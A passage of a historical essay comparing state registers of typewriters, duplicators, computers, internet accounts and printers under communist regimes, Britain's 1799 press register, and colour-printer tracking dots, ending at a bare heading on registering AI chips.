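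Screen printing needed even less equipment. The printer stretches fine cloth over a frame, blocks the mesh except where the letters should be, and pushes ink through it onto the page with a flat blade. The Warsaw chemist Witold Łuczywo developed a version for home use. Printing ink was a black-market item, so the printers used watered-down laundry paste and occasionally custard powder instead.

The government knew about this technique, because hand screen-printing devices are the last item on its 1984 list. Owners of home-made frames therefore had to declare them. But the registration form had fields for a serial number, a maker, and the date and source of acquisition. A frame built from wood and cloth had no serial number, and no shop or factory had a record of it.

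People also built larger machines. *Duplicator Underground*, a collection on Polish independent publishing, includes a chapter by Jan Strękowski on the underground production of printing equipment. A competent metalworker could copy the drum and rollers of an office duplicator, and many Polish metalworkers belonged to Solidarity.

Other publishers used the state's own machines. The secret printing of Konwicki's novel was an early example of this method, which later became common. A register could not prevent it, since the press was at its registered location. An inspector's best chance of detecting it was to compare the order book with the paper used. A run of 3,000 copies of a 200-page book in a small format takes about three-quarters of a tonne of ordinary paper, an amount hard to explain as accidental loss. But the employees who printed the book at night might also have recorded the waste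 and spoiled sheets.

Trade unions and Polish émigrés in the West sent duplicators, ink and stencils too, often hidden among relief supplies. Recipients could hardly register a smuggled duplicator truthfully, because they would have had to state on the form where they got it, so the state had to rely mainly on border checks to control these machines.

Volunteers then had to hide the work and move the copies. The writer Bronisław Wildstein, in the Bush Center's *Bronislaw Wildstein Underground Publications*, describes printers who shut themselves in a hidden basement for several days to finish a large edition, while one person cooked for them and another brought the food. When the printers left, another group collected the copies. Only a very small circle knew how the whole system worked, so the police could catch a courier without finding the press.

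### What martial law added

On 12 December 1981 the Council of State adopted the decree that introduced martial law, which lasted until 22 July 1983. Bagieńska-Masiota writes that the decree banned individuals, trade unions and social organisations from using their printing equipment. State bodies and cooperatives could keep using theirs only with written consent from a superior, such as a minister or provincial governor. Existing permits to publish newspapers and magazines lapsed, and the exemption for union bulletins ended.

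The decree also set prison terms of up to five years for anyone who made, stored or carried a text containing false news that might cause public unrest, or any news that might weaken the country's defences. The term was one to ten years for people who used print or another mass medium. Courts could confiscate the equipment even if it belonged to someone else.

Anyone who had reliable information about such an offence and did not report it, such as a neighbour who knew about a duplicator printing forbidden news, risked six months to five years in prison. People who kept quiet because they feared prosecution for themselves or a close relative were exempt.

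The government treated amateur radio similarly. It cancelled all permits for private and club transmitters and made the owners hand over their sets for storage. The permits presumably gave officials a list of owners to pursue, which they lacked for home-made printing frames.

The legal status of typewriters was less certain. Culture.pl reports that people could face punishment for owning a duplicator or a typewriter. But the ban, as Bagieńska-Masiota summarises it, applied to using equipment that produced "prints and illustrations" by any means, and did not mention typewriters. A police officer could have interpreted it broadly to cover them, or treated a typewriter found beside leaflets as a tool of the offence and left the court to confiscate it.

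### Seizures and the limits of police knowledge

The Sejm Library records that the authorities confiscated paper, typewriters and duplicators, but it gives no totals. *The Operational Strategy of the Security Service (SB) towards the Second Circulation* notes that few publications deal with the political police's operations against independent publishers. Even a total would not show how much the seizures hurt the underground without an estimate of how many machines it had. Losing 1,000 duplicators would have crippled an underground that had 1,200, but only inconvenienced one that had 10,000 and could build more.

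The machines that Solidarity branches had used openly in 1980 and 1981 were presumably the easiest for the authorities to seize, because they stood in known offices and many people had seen them in use. Publishers who had kept their equipment in private hands from the start had less of it at risk on the first night of martial law.

The figures for intercepted mail are better. By the end of 1982, censors had checked 82.8 million letters, according to research that Bagieńska-Masiota cites. They passed 129,000 of these, about one in 640, to the police for operations, and 9,000 for legal proceedings. They also confiscated 930,000 letters, telexes and telegrams. The state could evidently process paper on this scale when it all passed through state sorting offices, but underground publishers avoided those offices by carrying their books by hand.

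*Wojna na znużenie. NOW-a a aparat przemocy 1982–1989* (roughly, "a war of weariness") follows the police campaign against NOW-a, a leading underground publishing house. After martial law ended, the authorities avoided mass arrests and imprisonment and relied on subtler harassment. A lack of solid intelligence about the publisher's network held the police back most.

The 1984 register was in force for most of that campaign, and the police could have started with it if it had been a good guide to the underground's machines. Instead they depended on agents and informers, as the Securitate and the Stasi did.

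### Whether the register made a difference

An obvious objection is that Poland and Romania differed in much more than their registers. Romanian courts gave Radu Filipescu ten years for leaflets, while Polish publishers in the late 1970s could print their addresses and keep publishing. Poland also had a mass movement whose members would hide a press, carry parcels or steal paper. On this view, fear and popular support explain why samizdat was scarce in Romania and abundant in Poland, and the contrast is little evidence of what registers do.

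Poland's 1949 and 1965 rules on registering printing equipment stayed in force until August 1984. Under them, the country went from having no organised underground press in the early 1970s to gaining hundreds of unlicensed journals in a few months of 1980. The register can't explain this growth, because the written rules had barely changed. Enforcement probably had changed, since officials negotiating with Solidarity had good reason to leave its duplicators alone.

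Popular support also mattered because a printing press is hard to keep secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people know about a basement press, including the printers, cooks, drivers and neighbours. If each has a 1 per cent chance of informing the police, the press has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret. If fear or hostility raises each person's chance of informing to 5 per cent, the press's chance of staying secret falls to 36 per cent. This difference illustrates why the same duplicator might go undetected for years in Gdańsk but only a few weeks in Bucharest.

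The reply therefore explains most of the gap between the two countries. Poland would probably still have had a large underground press under Romania's typewriter decree. This also means that the Polish register depended on people declaring their machines, and on neighbours and colleagues reporting those who did not.

The register worked well for licensed printers, office copiers and the duplicators of organisations that wanted to remain legal. Buyers of ink and stencils also needed a registration document, which may be one reason why underground printers used laundry paste and why the volumes of Miłosz's poems came out uneven and hard to read. General shortages would have had the same effect, and the two causes cannot be separated.

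The state had the most control over equipment that people could not easily make. Anyone with some patience could build a screen-printing frame from wood and cloth. An offset press contains precisely made cylinders and needs special plates, so most publishers who wanted one had to get access to one in a state printing house, buy one that had come from there, or wait for a delivery from abroad.

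## Computers, printers and copy shops under communist governments

In the 1980s, a person with a computer and a printer could produce any number of clean copies at home. Soviet officials kept most computers inside institutions, where staff could monitor their use. Cuba barred ordinary citizens from buying computers until 2008. China required internet users to register their details with the police, and North Korea registered the computers themselves.

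### Soviet computers at work and at home

In 1985 the Soviet leadership endorsed a plan to put as many as ten million personal computers into schools within a decade, hoping to produce more programmers and a more productive economy. But the CIA pointed out that November, in *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program*, that a computer with a printer was also a potential printing press. People could also share texts on floppy disks, which anyone with a second computer could copy without retyping. The agency thought officials also worried that factory managers might use computers to challenge the planners' production quotas.

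Some officials preferred mainframes, large computers that many people share. Yuriy Nesterikhin, who directed an institute of the Academy of Sciences, argued in a newspaper that personal computers were a "borrowed idea" that had to be adapted to Soviet conditions. The CIA noted that mainframes were easier to control, but Nesterikhin doesn't mention control in the quoted part of his argument.

The historian Loren Graham argued that computers challenged the Soviet state's control over information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Import Computer Technology* (1985). The article also reported that officials kept computers inside scientific institutions and connected the small ones to a mainframe so that nobody could work on them in secret. For schools, Soviet buyers wanted sets of 16 to 20 computers, each with one shared printer and a station from which the teacher could monitor the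 pupils. Sharing a printer would have limited private copying, but it also cost less.

The rules on owning a computer at home are less clear. Time reported that ordinary citizens could not, but a broadcaster's bulletin of December 1985 was titled "Home Computers Have Gone On Sale", so any ban on private ownership had ended or lost much of its force by then. The bulletin is cited in the notes to *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), the proceedings of a conference that the CIA convened.

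Most people in the Soviet Union still could not get a computer. The Agat, a Soviet copy of the Apple II, cost up to 3,000 roubles and was unreliable. Soviet industry was due to deliver about 1,300 computers to schools in 1985, and at that rate the first million would have taken more than 700 years. In early 1988 Western experts estimated that the country had under 100,000 computers, or fewer than one for every 2,800 people. This scarcity limited private copying even where no rule restricted it.

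Computers were not always so scarce under communist rule. In Hungary, private owners had tens of thousands of them in the 1980s, far more than workplaces did, according to Inventing Europe's *Computing is for everyone*. Soviet enthusiasts also managed to get or build computers. In *Red Clones*, Stachniak (2015) traces a Soviet hobby movement back to the early 1980s, although Graham believed the country had no hackers.

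One private owner was Lev Timofeyev, a human rights activist who had spent two years in prison for books that criticised the Soviet economy. *The Soviets Start Learning Their Bits and Bytes* (Galuszka, Dryden and Brady, 1988) describes how he produced a journal called *Referendum* in his Moscow flat with a Toshiba portable computer and a Kodak printer. He printed 100 copies every two weeks. A typist making five carbon copies at a time would have had to type each issue 20 times.

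Timofeyev let an American business magazine photograph him at work, so he was not hiding his computer from the police. He expected the authorities to write new rules that would "put people like me out of business", which suggests that he knew of no existing rule that did so. Airport customs officers were letting Soviet travellers bring in computers, even though the state still monitored photocopiers.

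There is no known Soviet rule that made owners register personal computers. The CIA's 1985 paper discussed how computers threatened party control but did not mention such a rule, although it would have been relevant. This omission does not prove that no rule existed, because a ministry could have issued unpublished instructions and institutions probably kept inventories of their own equipment. But a secret rule for private owners is as unlikely for computers as it was for typewriters.

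The Soviet state guarded photocopiers but let in computers with printers. Tech Monitor had expected the KGB to object to personal computers because their printers could also reproduce text. But factories needed computers. Most enterprises had had to cover their own costs since 1 January 1988, and a tractor works outside Moscow had bought about 50 IBM machines to track its stock and productivity. A small home printer was also much slower than an office copier, so the copier remained the greater threat to the state because it was better suited to printing thousands of leaflets.

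The state controlled computers in institutions mainly by restricting access to the room and the mainframe. It apparently had no system for tracking the few computers in homes, but the police could still prosecute an owner over a text, as they had prosecuted Timofeyev over his books.

### Cuba's limits on buying

Until 2008, only foreigners and companies could buy computers in Cuba, according to Trend's *Cuba lifts ban on computer and DVD player sales* (2008), which drew on Reuters. A state that controls the shops and the border can keep computers out of most homes without a list of owners.

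In March 2008, the month after Fidel Castro retired, an internal Cuban government memo authorised computer sales to anybody who could pay. The only reason the memo gave was a better electricity supply, according to Mail & Guardian's *Cuba eases curb on sale of TVs and computers* (2008). Electricity was a real constraint, since Cubans had to wait until 2009 to buy air conditioners and 2010 to buy toasters. But customs officers also seized DVD players at the airport until 2007, and DVD players use very little power, so the government probably had political reasons for the restrictions too.

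The first computers went on sale in Cuba on 2 May 2008. A desktop machine with a monitor cost nearly $780, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cubans finally log on to the computer age* (2008) reported that few Cubans could afford it. Internet access remained limited to workplaces, schools and universities, according to The Irish Times' *Cuba lifts ban on home computers*. Cubans could now lawfully write and store texts on a home computer but still had to go through an institution to send them over the internet.

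After the 2008 change, the Cuban state relied more on controlling internet connections than computer purchases. There is little evidence of how it had treated people who obtained a computer before then. The airport seizures suggest that officials confiscated forbidden equipment, but they involved DVD players, and the press reports don't establish exactly what the law said.

### China's register of internet users

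In February 1996, China's Ministry of Public Security ordered all internet users to register with the police within 30 days. The Los Angeles Times reported the order in *China Orders Net Users to Register With Police*, citing the state news agency, before the government had published the detailed rules.

China's Ministry of Public Security set out a fuller system on 30 December 1997 in the *Computer Information Network International Interconnection Security Protection Management Rules*. New users filled in a form when they signed up with an internet provider, which had to report its users to the police and keep the information current. Organisations that connected to the internet also had to file with the police within 30 days, and the police kept a file on each one.

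The decree required people to file a form for connecting to the internet, not for owning a computer. The form may have asked about equipment, but a person who only typed and printed at home did not have to file it.

Users could not lend or transfer their accounts, just as Romanians could not lend their typewriters. Otherwise the police would have had the wrong name for whatever a borrower wrote.

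The decree also required providers to record who gave them material to publish and to check the material against nine categories of banned content, which included rumours, calls to overthrow the socialist system and anything that harmed the prestige of state bodies. A provider that found such material had to keep the records and report it to the police within 24 hours. Polish printers had kept order books with similar details, but an internet provider could collect many of these details automatically.

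The penalties for paperwork offences were fairly light. Anyone who failed to file risked a warning or a shutdown of up to six months. For lending accounts, the police first issued a warning and an order to stop. If an organisation ignored the order, the police could fine it up to 50,000 yuan and the staff responsible up to 5,000 yuan each. They could impose the same fines immediately for spreading banned content, and serious cases could lead to criminal charges. The decree let the police confiscate illegal income but did not mention confiscating computers.

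The decree sets out the police's powers but doesn't show how often they used them. The government revised it in 2011, and filing has continued. According to the *Website Public Security Filing Process Guide*, which the Chinese cloud company Unicloud wrote for its customers, the owner of a new website must file with the police within 30 days of putting it online.

### Internet cafés and copy shops in Lhasa

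Café workers in Xining and Lhasa told the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, that police had installed tracking software on café computers and came back regularly to see which websites customers had visited. Police in these Tibetan areas found that this was not enough, because many people used each computer and the software could not identify which customer had visited a banned site.

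A hypothetical café with 30 computers and 210 customers a day averages seven users per computer each day, or about 200 a month. An officer who knows which computer was used to open a forbidden page that month, but not the day or time, has about 200 suspects. Knowing the exact time helps only if somebody recorded who was using the computer.

Lhasa then introduced an internet card that linked each user's name to the websites they visited. An 18-year-old told the group that he and his friends would find a way around it. In August 2010, an industry official said every internet café in the country had to install a real-name system, according to Eurasia Review's *Tibet Steps Up Internet Censorship*. A café owner in Lhasa confirmed that the system was already in use there.

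The police in Lhasa applied the same approach to photocopiers, which had no connection to the internet. China Daily (2010) reported in May that copy shops in the city would have to record each private customer's name, address, and type and number of identity card. For companies and other organisations, shops would have to record the name and address, what was copied and how many times, and the employee who handled the job. Operators also needed permission to run a shop. Officials said the rules were meant to stop criminals from using copiers for illegal activities.

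Lhasa shopkeepers gave a narrower explanation, telling the BBC that the authorities were particularly concerned about material in Tibetan. The city had seen serious riots in March 2008, and leaflets were an obvious way to call people onto the streets. A log of customers would help police trace a leaflet only if they could find the shop that had copied it, but having to show an identity card might deter people from bringing in a leaflet at all.

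It is unclear how quickly the rule took effect. A public security official in Lhasa said that it was "being implemented right now", according to a New York Times report carried by NDTV as *China Aims to Stifle Tibet's Photocopiers*. But an employee of one copy shop had received no notice about registering customers, according to Friends of Tibet New Zealand's *Lhasa to tighten rules for copy shops*. These statements could both be true in the first weeks of a new rule. Neither shows how many shops later complied, and there is no well-documented case of a shopkeeper or customer being punished.

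### North Korea's register of devices

North Korea registers computers much as Romania registered typewriters. In November 2023, the police ministry told the heads of neighbourhood-watch units to visit every home and order residents to register all laptops and tablets, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea cracks down on unregistered laptops and tablets*. Residents had to sign to confirm that they had read and understood the order. The broadcaster relied on anonymous residents of one northern province, so the procedure may have differed elsewhere.

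One of these residents said people used to carry their computers to a police office or post office, but could now go to the head of their unit and write down the computer's model, its year of manufacture, and when and how they got it. Poland's 1984 form also included a question about where the owner's duplicator came from.

The new procedure saved owners a journey but didn't require anyone to inspect the computer, so an owner could report one laptop and hide another, as the Bugans did with their typewriters. But the head of the unit lives nearby and may know who has a laptop. North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK IT product management borrows from the past* predicted that these local heads would protect their neighbours, and that people would register only some devices and use bribes to keep others unregistered.

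The written law is better documented than its enforcement. Under a 2023 revision of the Radio Wave Control Law, a buyer must register electronic equipment with the state within ten days, and inspectors must examine it if they did not do so before the sale. 38 North's *North Korea's Revised Radio Wave Control Law* (2025) explains that the owner receives separate certificates for inspection and registration. The law covers smartphones, anything that receives satellite navigation signals, equipment in cars and ships, and equipment donated by foreigners. An ordinary laptop does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the police may have based their order on another rule.

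In North Korea, inspections continue after registration. About two years after the ruling party's January 2021 congress, an order told phone users and registered computer users to visit a service centre or secret police office by the end of August for a stamp confirming that they had updated their software. Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country, reported that people suspected the update was an excuse to inspect their devices. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an officer who examines a computer can see the files on it, whereas a Romanian officer who examined a typewriter could not tell what its owner had typed.

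Some devices may now stop working if they are not registered. In the mining city of Tanchon, owners of portable video players had to take them to a state service centre with an identity card, according to a single anonymous source quoted by Daily NK. The centre registered one user per device, and unregistered players would no longer play videos. If this is accurate, the state can make an unregistered player useless without finding it, whereas an unregistered typewriter worked as well as a registered one. A skilled technician might be able to remove the block.

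The punishment for failing to register a laptop is unclear. The authorities have also restricted computers for reasons largely unrelated to dissidents. In September 2017 they limited the use of portable computers and memory chips in offices after thieves stole laptops containing sensitive information, according to anonymous sources in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Restricts Use of Laptop Computers Amid Security Concerns*.

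By 2025 North Korea was also tying office computers to particular people, according to one contact inside the country. The contact told Asiapress (2025) that new desktop computers had passwords so that only the authorised user could operate them, and that those at the police and secret police ministries also had fingerprint readers. The contact said that other organisations would get the new computers as their budgets allowed, so many offices were probably still using older ones.

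### From the machine to the account

Networks could explain why governments shifted from controlling machines to controlling accounts. A message sent from a computer has no identifying marks like those a typewriter leaves, and its author can send it from any computer with a connection. But the message has to pass through a provider, which can record the account and the time, so a list of account holders is more useful to the police than a list of computers.

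China's rules fit this explanation, and so does the order in which Cuba relaxed its controls. The Cuban government let people buy computers while it still restricted the internet, as one would expect if it considered internet access more dangerous than computers. North Korea also fits. Almost nobody there can use the global internet, and people pass foreign films to each other by hand, so the police can't rely on an internet provider's records and have more reason to inspect devices.

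The Soviet case does not fit this explanation. Timofeyev printed his journal at home without any network, and as far as anyone knows, the state still did not register his computer. A shortage of computers, pressure from industry and Gorbachev's reforms better explain the lack of registration.

The number of people who share a machine matters even when the machine is not connected to anything. Police in Lhasa wanted the names of copy shop customers because many people used each copier, and Soviet institutes required signatures for copying long before they had networks.

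There is also no good evidence that any of these governments set up a register of private computers and later dropped it because of the internet. China began by registering users and connections, and Cuba restricted sales. The change from registering machines to registering users and connections is clearest between Romania in 1983 and China in 1997, but these were different governments with different machines to control. North Korea, the one country here with a register of private computers, has kept it and added passwords and fingerprints.

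## How registers of machines became tools of political control

Romania, the Soviet Union, East Germany and Poland all wanted to control copying but gave different officials different powers over the machines. The table compares the rules for typewriters, copiers and printing equipment.

| | Romania (1983) | Soviet Union (to 1989) | East Germany (1950 and 1959 rules) | Poland (1984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
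| Machines covered | Typewriters and copying machines | Photocopiers and duplicators; typewriters in offices and shops, through specimens only | Equipment of printing and duplicating firms; any machine used to duplicate a text | 14 kinds of printing and copying equipment, but not typewriters |
| Holder of the register | Militia | Interior Ministry, at least in part, for copiers; KGB for specimens | People's Police for firms; councils and the Ministry of Culture for texts | Ministries and provincial administrations; censors in an emergency |
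| Power to refuse | Yes, if the owner was a "danger" to order or security | Yes for copiers; none known for typewriters | Yes, for each text | Yes for commercial printers; other organisations only had to register small machines |
| Type specimen | Almost certainly | Yes, from offices and shops | Not under these rules; the Stasi collected its own | No, only impressions of rubber stamps |
| Inspection | Reportedly every year, plus visits to suspects | KGB staff tested the security of copying rooms | Police could enter firms' workrooms | New registration by the end of 1984; printers kept order books |
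| Penalty | Loss of the machine; one unconfirmed report of a jail term | Reproach for careless offices; prison for forbidden texts | Fine, usually 10 to 300 marks; confiscation | Loss of the permit or registration; prison only under other laws |
| Known effect | No known arrest through a specimen | One journal traced to an office typewriter, in Mikoyan's account | Results of typewriter tracing unknown; church duplicators printed opposition papers | Controlled lawful printers; a large underground press grew anyway |

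The evidence in the last row is the weakest because it relies on individual cases rather than police figures. The rest of the table shows that Romania was the only country where the police held the register, refused owners on political grounds, took specimens from private typewriters and called the machines back for inspection.

### From a list to an instrument

A list of owners does little harm until an official can act on it. If a Romanian schoolteacher had declared her typewriter to a trade ministry that could neither refuse her nor take a sample of her typing, the state would have learned only her address and what she owned. The actual rules gave officers several further powers over her.

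The militia held the register, so its officers could check the teacher's name against what the police already knew about her without asking another ministry. Polish censors needed a special order to obtain the 1984 register in an emergency. A request between two offices is a small obstacle in a one-party state, but it creates a written record and involves a second official who might object.

The ground for refusal, that the teacher might become a "danger to public order or state security", was so vague that she could not disprove it. A Polish printer whose premises were unsafe could at least repair them.

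She apparently could not appeal either. A court that reviewed refusals would have had to define "danger", and its decisions might gradually have narrowed the definition. Without such a court, the officer's opinion was final. East Germans could at least appeal against a fine, so an official had to name a particular breach.

The type specimen linked the teacher to pages she had not signed. If a leaflet matched several machines, including hers, the police could use her political record to decide whether to come to her first.

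Yearly inspections gave the police a chance to reconsider each owner's permit. Even if officers withdrew only a few permits each year, an owner's chance of losing the typewriter would have added up over a decade. No account describes officers withdrawing permits at inspections, but an owner who had signed a petition since the last inspection would have had reason to fear the next one.

Finally, officials could punish someone over a machine or a permit when it was awkward to punish them for the text. This mattered most in East Germany, where the Stasi worried about foreign opinion. Romanian prosecutors needed this option less, because they could already prosecute people for the text under Article 166.

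Of these powers, only the use of specimens required forensic skill. For confiscation, the plan reported in Romania in 1950, officials needed just the list and the freedom to decide whom to distrust.

### Political design and secondary use

The Romanian and Soviet controls were political from the start. The Romanian government wanted to stop leaflets in 1950, and samizdat was probably a target in 1983. The KGB collected type specimens to trace authors.

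Censors and political police wanted the typewriter and copier registers for their own work, so these registers are weak evidence for the common fear that one government will collect a list for a good reason and a later one will turn it against its critics. That would be secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which officials set up the register. These registers cannot show how often secondary use happens. Estimating that rate would require looking at many registers set up for harmless purposes and counting those that officials later misused.

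A few communist measures come closer. Under martial law, Polish officials could use ordinary amateur radio permits to find the sets they wanted handed over. East Germany's 1959 order on print permits served partly to ration materials, and the Stasi later recommended using it to punish petitioners quietly. But the order already required texts to follow socialist principles, so the Stasi was extending an existing political use.

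A register reused for political control can catch people whom an openly political register would miss, because owners decide whether to declare a machine before they know who will use the list. Suppose 1,000 people own duplicators, and 95 per cent would declare them to a government they trust but only 60 per cent to one they fear. A hostile government that inherits the trusted government's register gets 950 names. If it starts its own, it gets 600, and the missing 400 probably include many of the people it most wants to find.

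However, a hostile government can start its own register quickly. Romania seems to have given owners about a month to register in 1983. Not registering machines may therefore delay political control and make it less complete, but can't rule it out.

Looking at lists of machines under other political systems helps separate the effect of a register from the effect of the regime. Britain kept an openly political register of printing presses for seventy years. Modern colour printers in democracies leave traceable marks for the stated purpose of catching counterfeiters.

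### Britain's register of printing presses

Britain began to register printing presses in 1799, during its war with revolutionary France. Prescott (2000), in *The Unlawful Societies Act 1799*, traces the law to a secret committee of the House of Commons, which reported that radical societies were plotting with France to overthrow the government. People have long disputed how reliable that report was. The law banned several societies by name, including the United Irishmen and the London Corresponding Society, along with most others whose members swore secret oaths.

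The *Newspaper Publication Act* of 1798 had already dealt with anonymous newspapers, those printed and published by "Persons not known". The 1799 Act covered printing in general. As Prescott describes the bill, anyone with a press, or even with type, had to register with the clerk of the peace, a county official, who sent the information to the Home Office. Sellers of presses and type had to keep accounts for magistrates to inspect. Printers had to put their names and addresses on books and keep an archive of their work.

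Parliament exempted the king's printer and the two university presses. Members did not realise until the bill's third reading in May that it might also apply to their own printed papers, and they hurriedly added another exemption.

Like the Romanian decree, the Act had a political purpose. When the MP Henry Martin moved to amend it in March 1811, he recalled that Parliament had wanted to stop certain societies from secretly spreading seditious writing, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records a supporter of his bill saying in April that the printers of such papers had been very hard to find. Both governments faced unsigned political leaflets and chose a similar remedy.

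But Prescott mentions no power to refuse a press owner, who apparently had only to declare his press. The same law was stricter about public lectures, requiring a licence for the room that a magistrate could refuse at his discretion. When an MP asked whether this would apply even to lectures on astronomy, the prime minister, William Pitt, replied that these could be a cover for seditious ones.

#### How the Act worked in practice

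Prosecutors rarely used the Act against radical printers and usually charged men such as Richard Carlile with seditious libel or blasphemy instead. One likely reason is that a printer who had registered his press and put his name on a pamphlet had complied with the Act, and so could be prosecuted only for the pamphlet's contents.

A charge over a publication's contents gave the defendant some protection, because prosecutors had to persuade a jury. They could fail, as they had in 1794 when they tried leaders of the London Corresponding Society for treason. But the protection was limited, and Carlile still spent time in Dorchester prison.

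The Act was a heavier burden on ordinary printers. In an 1811 petition reproduced in Hansard, the printers, booksellers and publishers of the United Kingdom told Parliament that the law had harmed their trade. Parliament passed an act to explain and amend the law that year. Romanian typewriter owners had no comparable way to get the typewriter decree changed.

Some of the trouble probably came from private informers. C82's *Laws relating to printers*, an entry from a Victorian trade dictionary, shows that an informer received half of any penalty a magistrate imposed, so people could earn money by reporting harmless omissions. Under an amending act of 1839, a printer who left his name off a publication risked a fine of up to £5 per copy, or up to £5,000 for a run of 1,000. But the same act stopped certain cases already under way and allowed only the government's law officers to bring new ones.

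The register also outlasted the seditious societies it was meant to control. Hansard reports that supporters of the 1811 bill pointed out that these societies "no longer existed", yet Parliament kept the register of presses for another 58 years. Prescott writes that printers' returns ended in 1865, but Parliament repealed the relevant sections in the *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869*, seventy years after the original Act became law.

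Even then, Parliament required printers to keep a copy of each paid job for six months, marked with the customer's name and address, and to show it to a magistrate on request. The government had given up its list of presses but could still find out who had ordered a leaflet, much as Polish inspectors could from a printer's order book.

The ban on secret societies remained in force until 1967. In 1939 a Home Office official remarked that it could still be useful against the IRA and fascist organisations. By then lawyers had also noticed that the exemption for freemasons covered only lodges founded before 12 July 1799. Nobody suspected lodges founded later of treason, but their only protection was the Attorney General's agreement not to prosecute them.

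Britain is an imperfect comparison with Romania, because its government was also repressive in 1799. It had suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial, and it used spies. But opposition MPs could attack the bill openly, and their leader, George Tierney, called its printing clauses worse than censorship before publication. Radical printers suffered mostly through libel law, which would have worked without a register, so the register seems to have added fairly little to the government's power over them.

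### Yellow dots on colour prints

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. The dots are almost invisible on white paper but look black under blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published the code that one line of Xerox machines used.

According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that the printer repeats across the page. It records the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Below the top row, the seven positions in each column stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's number is the sum of the positions that have dots. Two digits of the serial number fit in one column, so the printer encodes 00654321 as 00, 65, 43 and 21.

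To write 43, for example, the printer places dots at 32, 8, 2 and 1. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a fifth in the top row. Dots in the leftmost column likewise keep the count odd in each row below the top one. If somebody misreads a single dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross.

Identifying a printer by its serial number is far more exact than comparing typewriters. In the earlier invented example, 40 registered typewriters matched one leaflet. An eight-digit serial number can distinguish 100 million printers, doesn't change as the machine wears, and can't easily be altered by the owner. Peter Crean, a Xerox researcher, told PC World in 2004, in a report that IT World Canada reprinted, that a chip near the laser added the dots.

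#### Who can read the code

At first only the manufacturers and the authorities they worked with could read the dots. Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked* (2005) reports that the Secret Service, the American agency that investigates counterfeiting, has admitted that the code was part of a deal with selected manufacturers, including Xerox and Canon. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) quotes researchers who found no law requiring manufacturers to add the dots or preventing them from stopping.

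Outsiders can now read many of the codes too. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that computer scientists there examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and wrote software that decodes the patterns. A private company hunting for a leaker can use this software. The scientists also developed a tool that disguises the dots, which a leaker can use to make prints anonymous.

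The number of printers that carry such codes is harder to establish. In 2015 EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* warned that government documents suggested a secret agreement covering all major manufacturers of colour laser printers. EFF did not know whether this was true, but advised people to assume that all modern models left some identifying mark. A page without yellow dots may still carry a code that nobody outside the industry has found.

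#### From the page to the buyer

The dots contain no name, so investigators need a record of who bought the printer. In the process EFF described in 2005, a distributor records the buyer when it sells a machine. Investigators later give the distributor the serial number from a suspicious page, and the distributor tells them who bought the machine. Manufacturers with access to the records can also look up the buyer.

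Together these sales records work as a register of printers, although owners don't have to register with the police. The records have gaps because owners may sell or give away printers privately, and hundreds of people may use the same printer in an office or copy shop. EFF took its test pages from copy shops in San Francisco, so the serial numbers on the pages would have led investigators to the shops. The time on the page might then have helped them find the customer in a payment record.

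Officials said the code was for catching counterfeiters of money, but police have put it to at least one other use. By 2004, Dutch railway police were using it to investigate forged train tickets. This is a modest extension, since both offences are forgery, and very different from hunting pamphleteers. But it shows that investigators will apply the code to other documents when it is useful.

Crean told EFF that Xerox answered the Secret Service's requests case by case and identified printers only in cases of suspected counterfeit money, never to trace pamphlets or letters. EFF replied that no American law required the government or the company to follow this policy. It also feared that an agency could obtain a whole customer database and search it without asking again. EFF reported no case in which officials had traced a political pamphlet this way.

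#### The Winner case

Press accounts often link printer tracking dots to the arrest of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, in June 2017. She had sent a secret report to a news outlet, which gave the government a copy to check. The published copy carried the dots, and journalists criticised the outlet for failing to protect its source.

The government had an easier way to find Winner. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the FBI agent's application for an arrest warrant, officials noticed that the pages seemed creased, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out. An audit showed that six people had printed it. Officials searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had e-mailed the news outlet. When Garrick questioned her on 3 June, two days after the FBI learned of the leak, she admitted printing and posting the report.

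Garrick does not mention yellow dots in the affidavit, but he states that it leaves out some of what he knew, so investigators may have decoded them without saying so. Fortune (2017) judged the traces on the work computers a far bigger giveaway, and the affidavit supports this. The dots could have identified an office printer and a time, but the agency's own logs showed who had used the printer.

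The Winner case is therefore poor evidence that the dots expose leakers. An employer that records every print job has little need for a code on the paper. In Soviet copying rooms, too, the person who wanted a copy could be identified from a signed request but not from a type specimen.

### Information, discretion and outside checks

Printer companies hold better information than the Romanian militia did. Their code identifies the exact machine and the time of printing, without yearly inspections. Yet there is no well-documented case of an American official using it against a pamphleteer. Precise records evidently don't lead to political control by themselves, although such use would be hard to detect because the authorities could keep it secret.

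Sales records would matter most if a hostile government came to power. If it wanted to trace printed leaflets, it would not have to order owners to identify themselves, since sales databases would already contain many of their names. It would only need the companies to share the data, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

The power to refuse has a more immediate effect. Romanian officers could take a typewriter from somebody who had typed nothing illegal. The British register gave officials no similar power over printers, and nobody needs police approval to buy a colour printer in the United States. In those systems the authorities can use the records to find a suspect, but not to decide who may own the machine.

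Courts and a free press limit what officials can do after that. British printers could have a jury trial and complain to Parliament, and American journalists and campaigners exposed the yellow dots without going to prison. These checks do not always work. Carlile went to prison despite a jury trial, and when EFF wrote about the dots in 2005, publicity had not led to an American law limiting their use.

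Romania differed from Britain and the United States in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much harm each one caused. The regime probably caused most of it. Officers could refuse a permit for almost any reason, with no court to overrule them and no newspaper to report it. They could have abused even a fairly crude list, though a better one would have let them harm more people, faster.

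## Proposals and laws for registering AI chips

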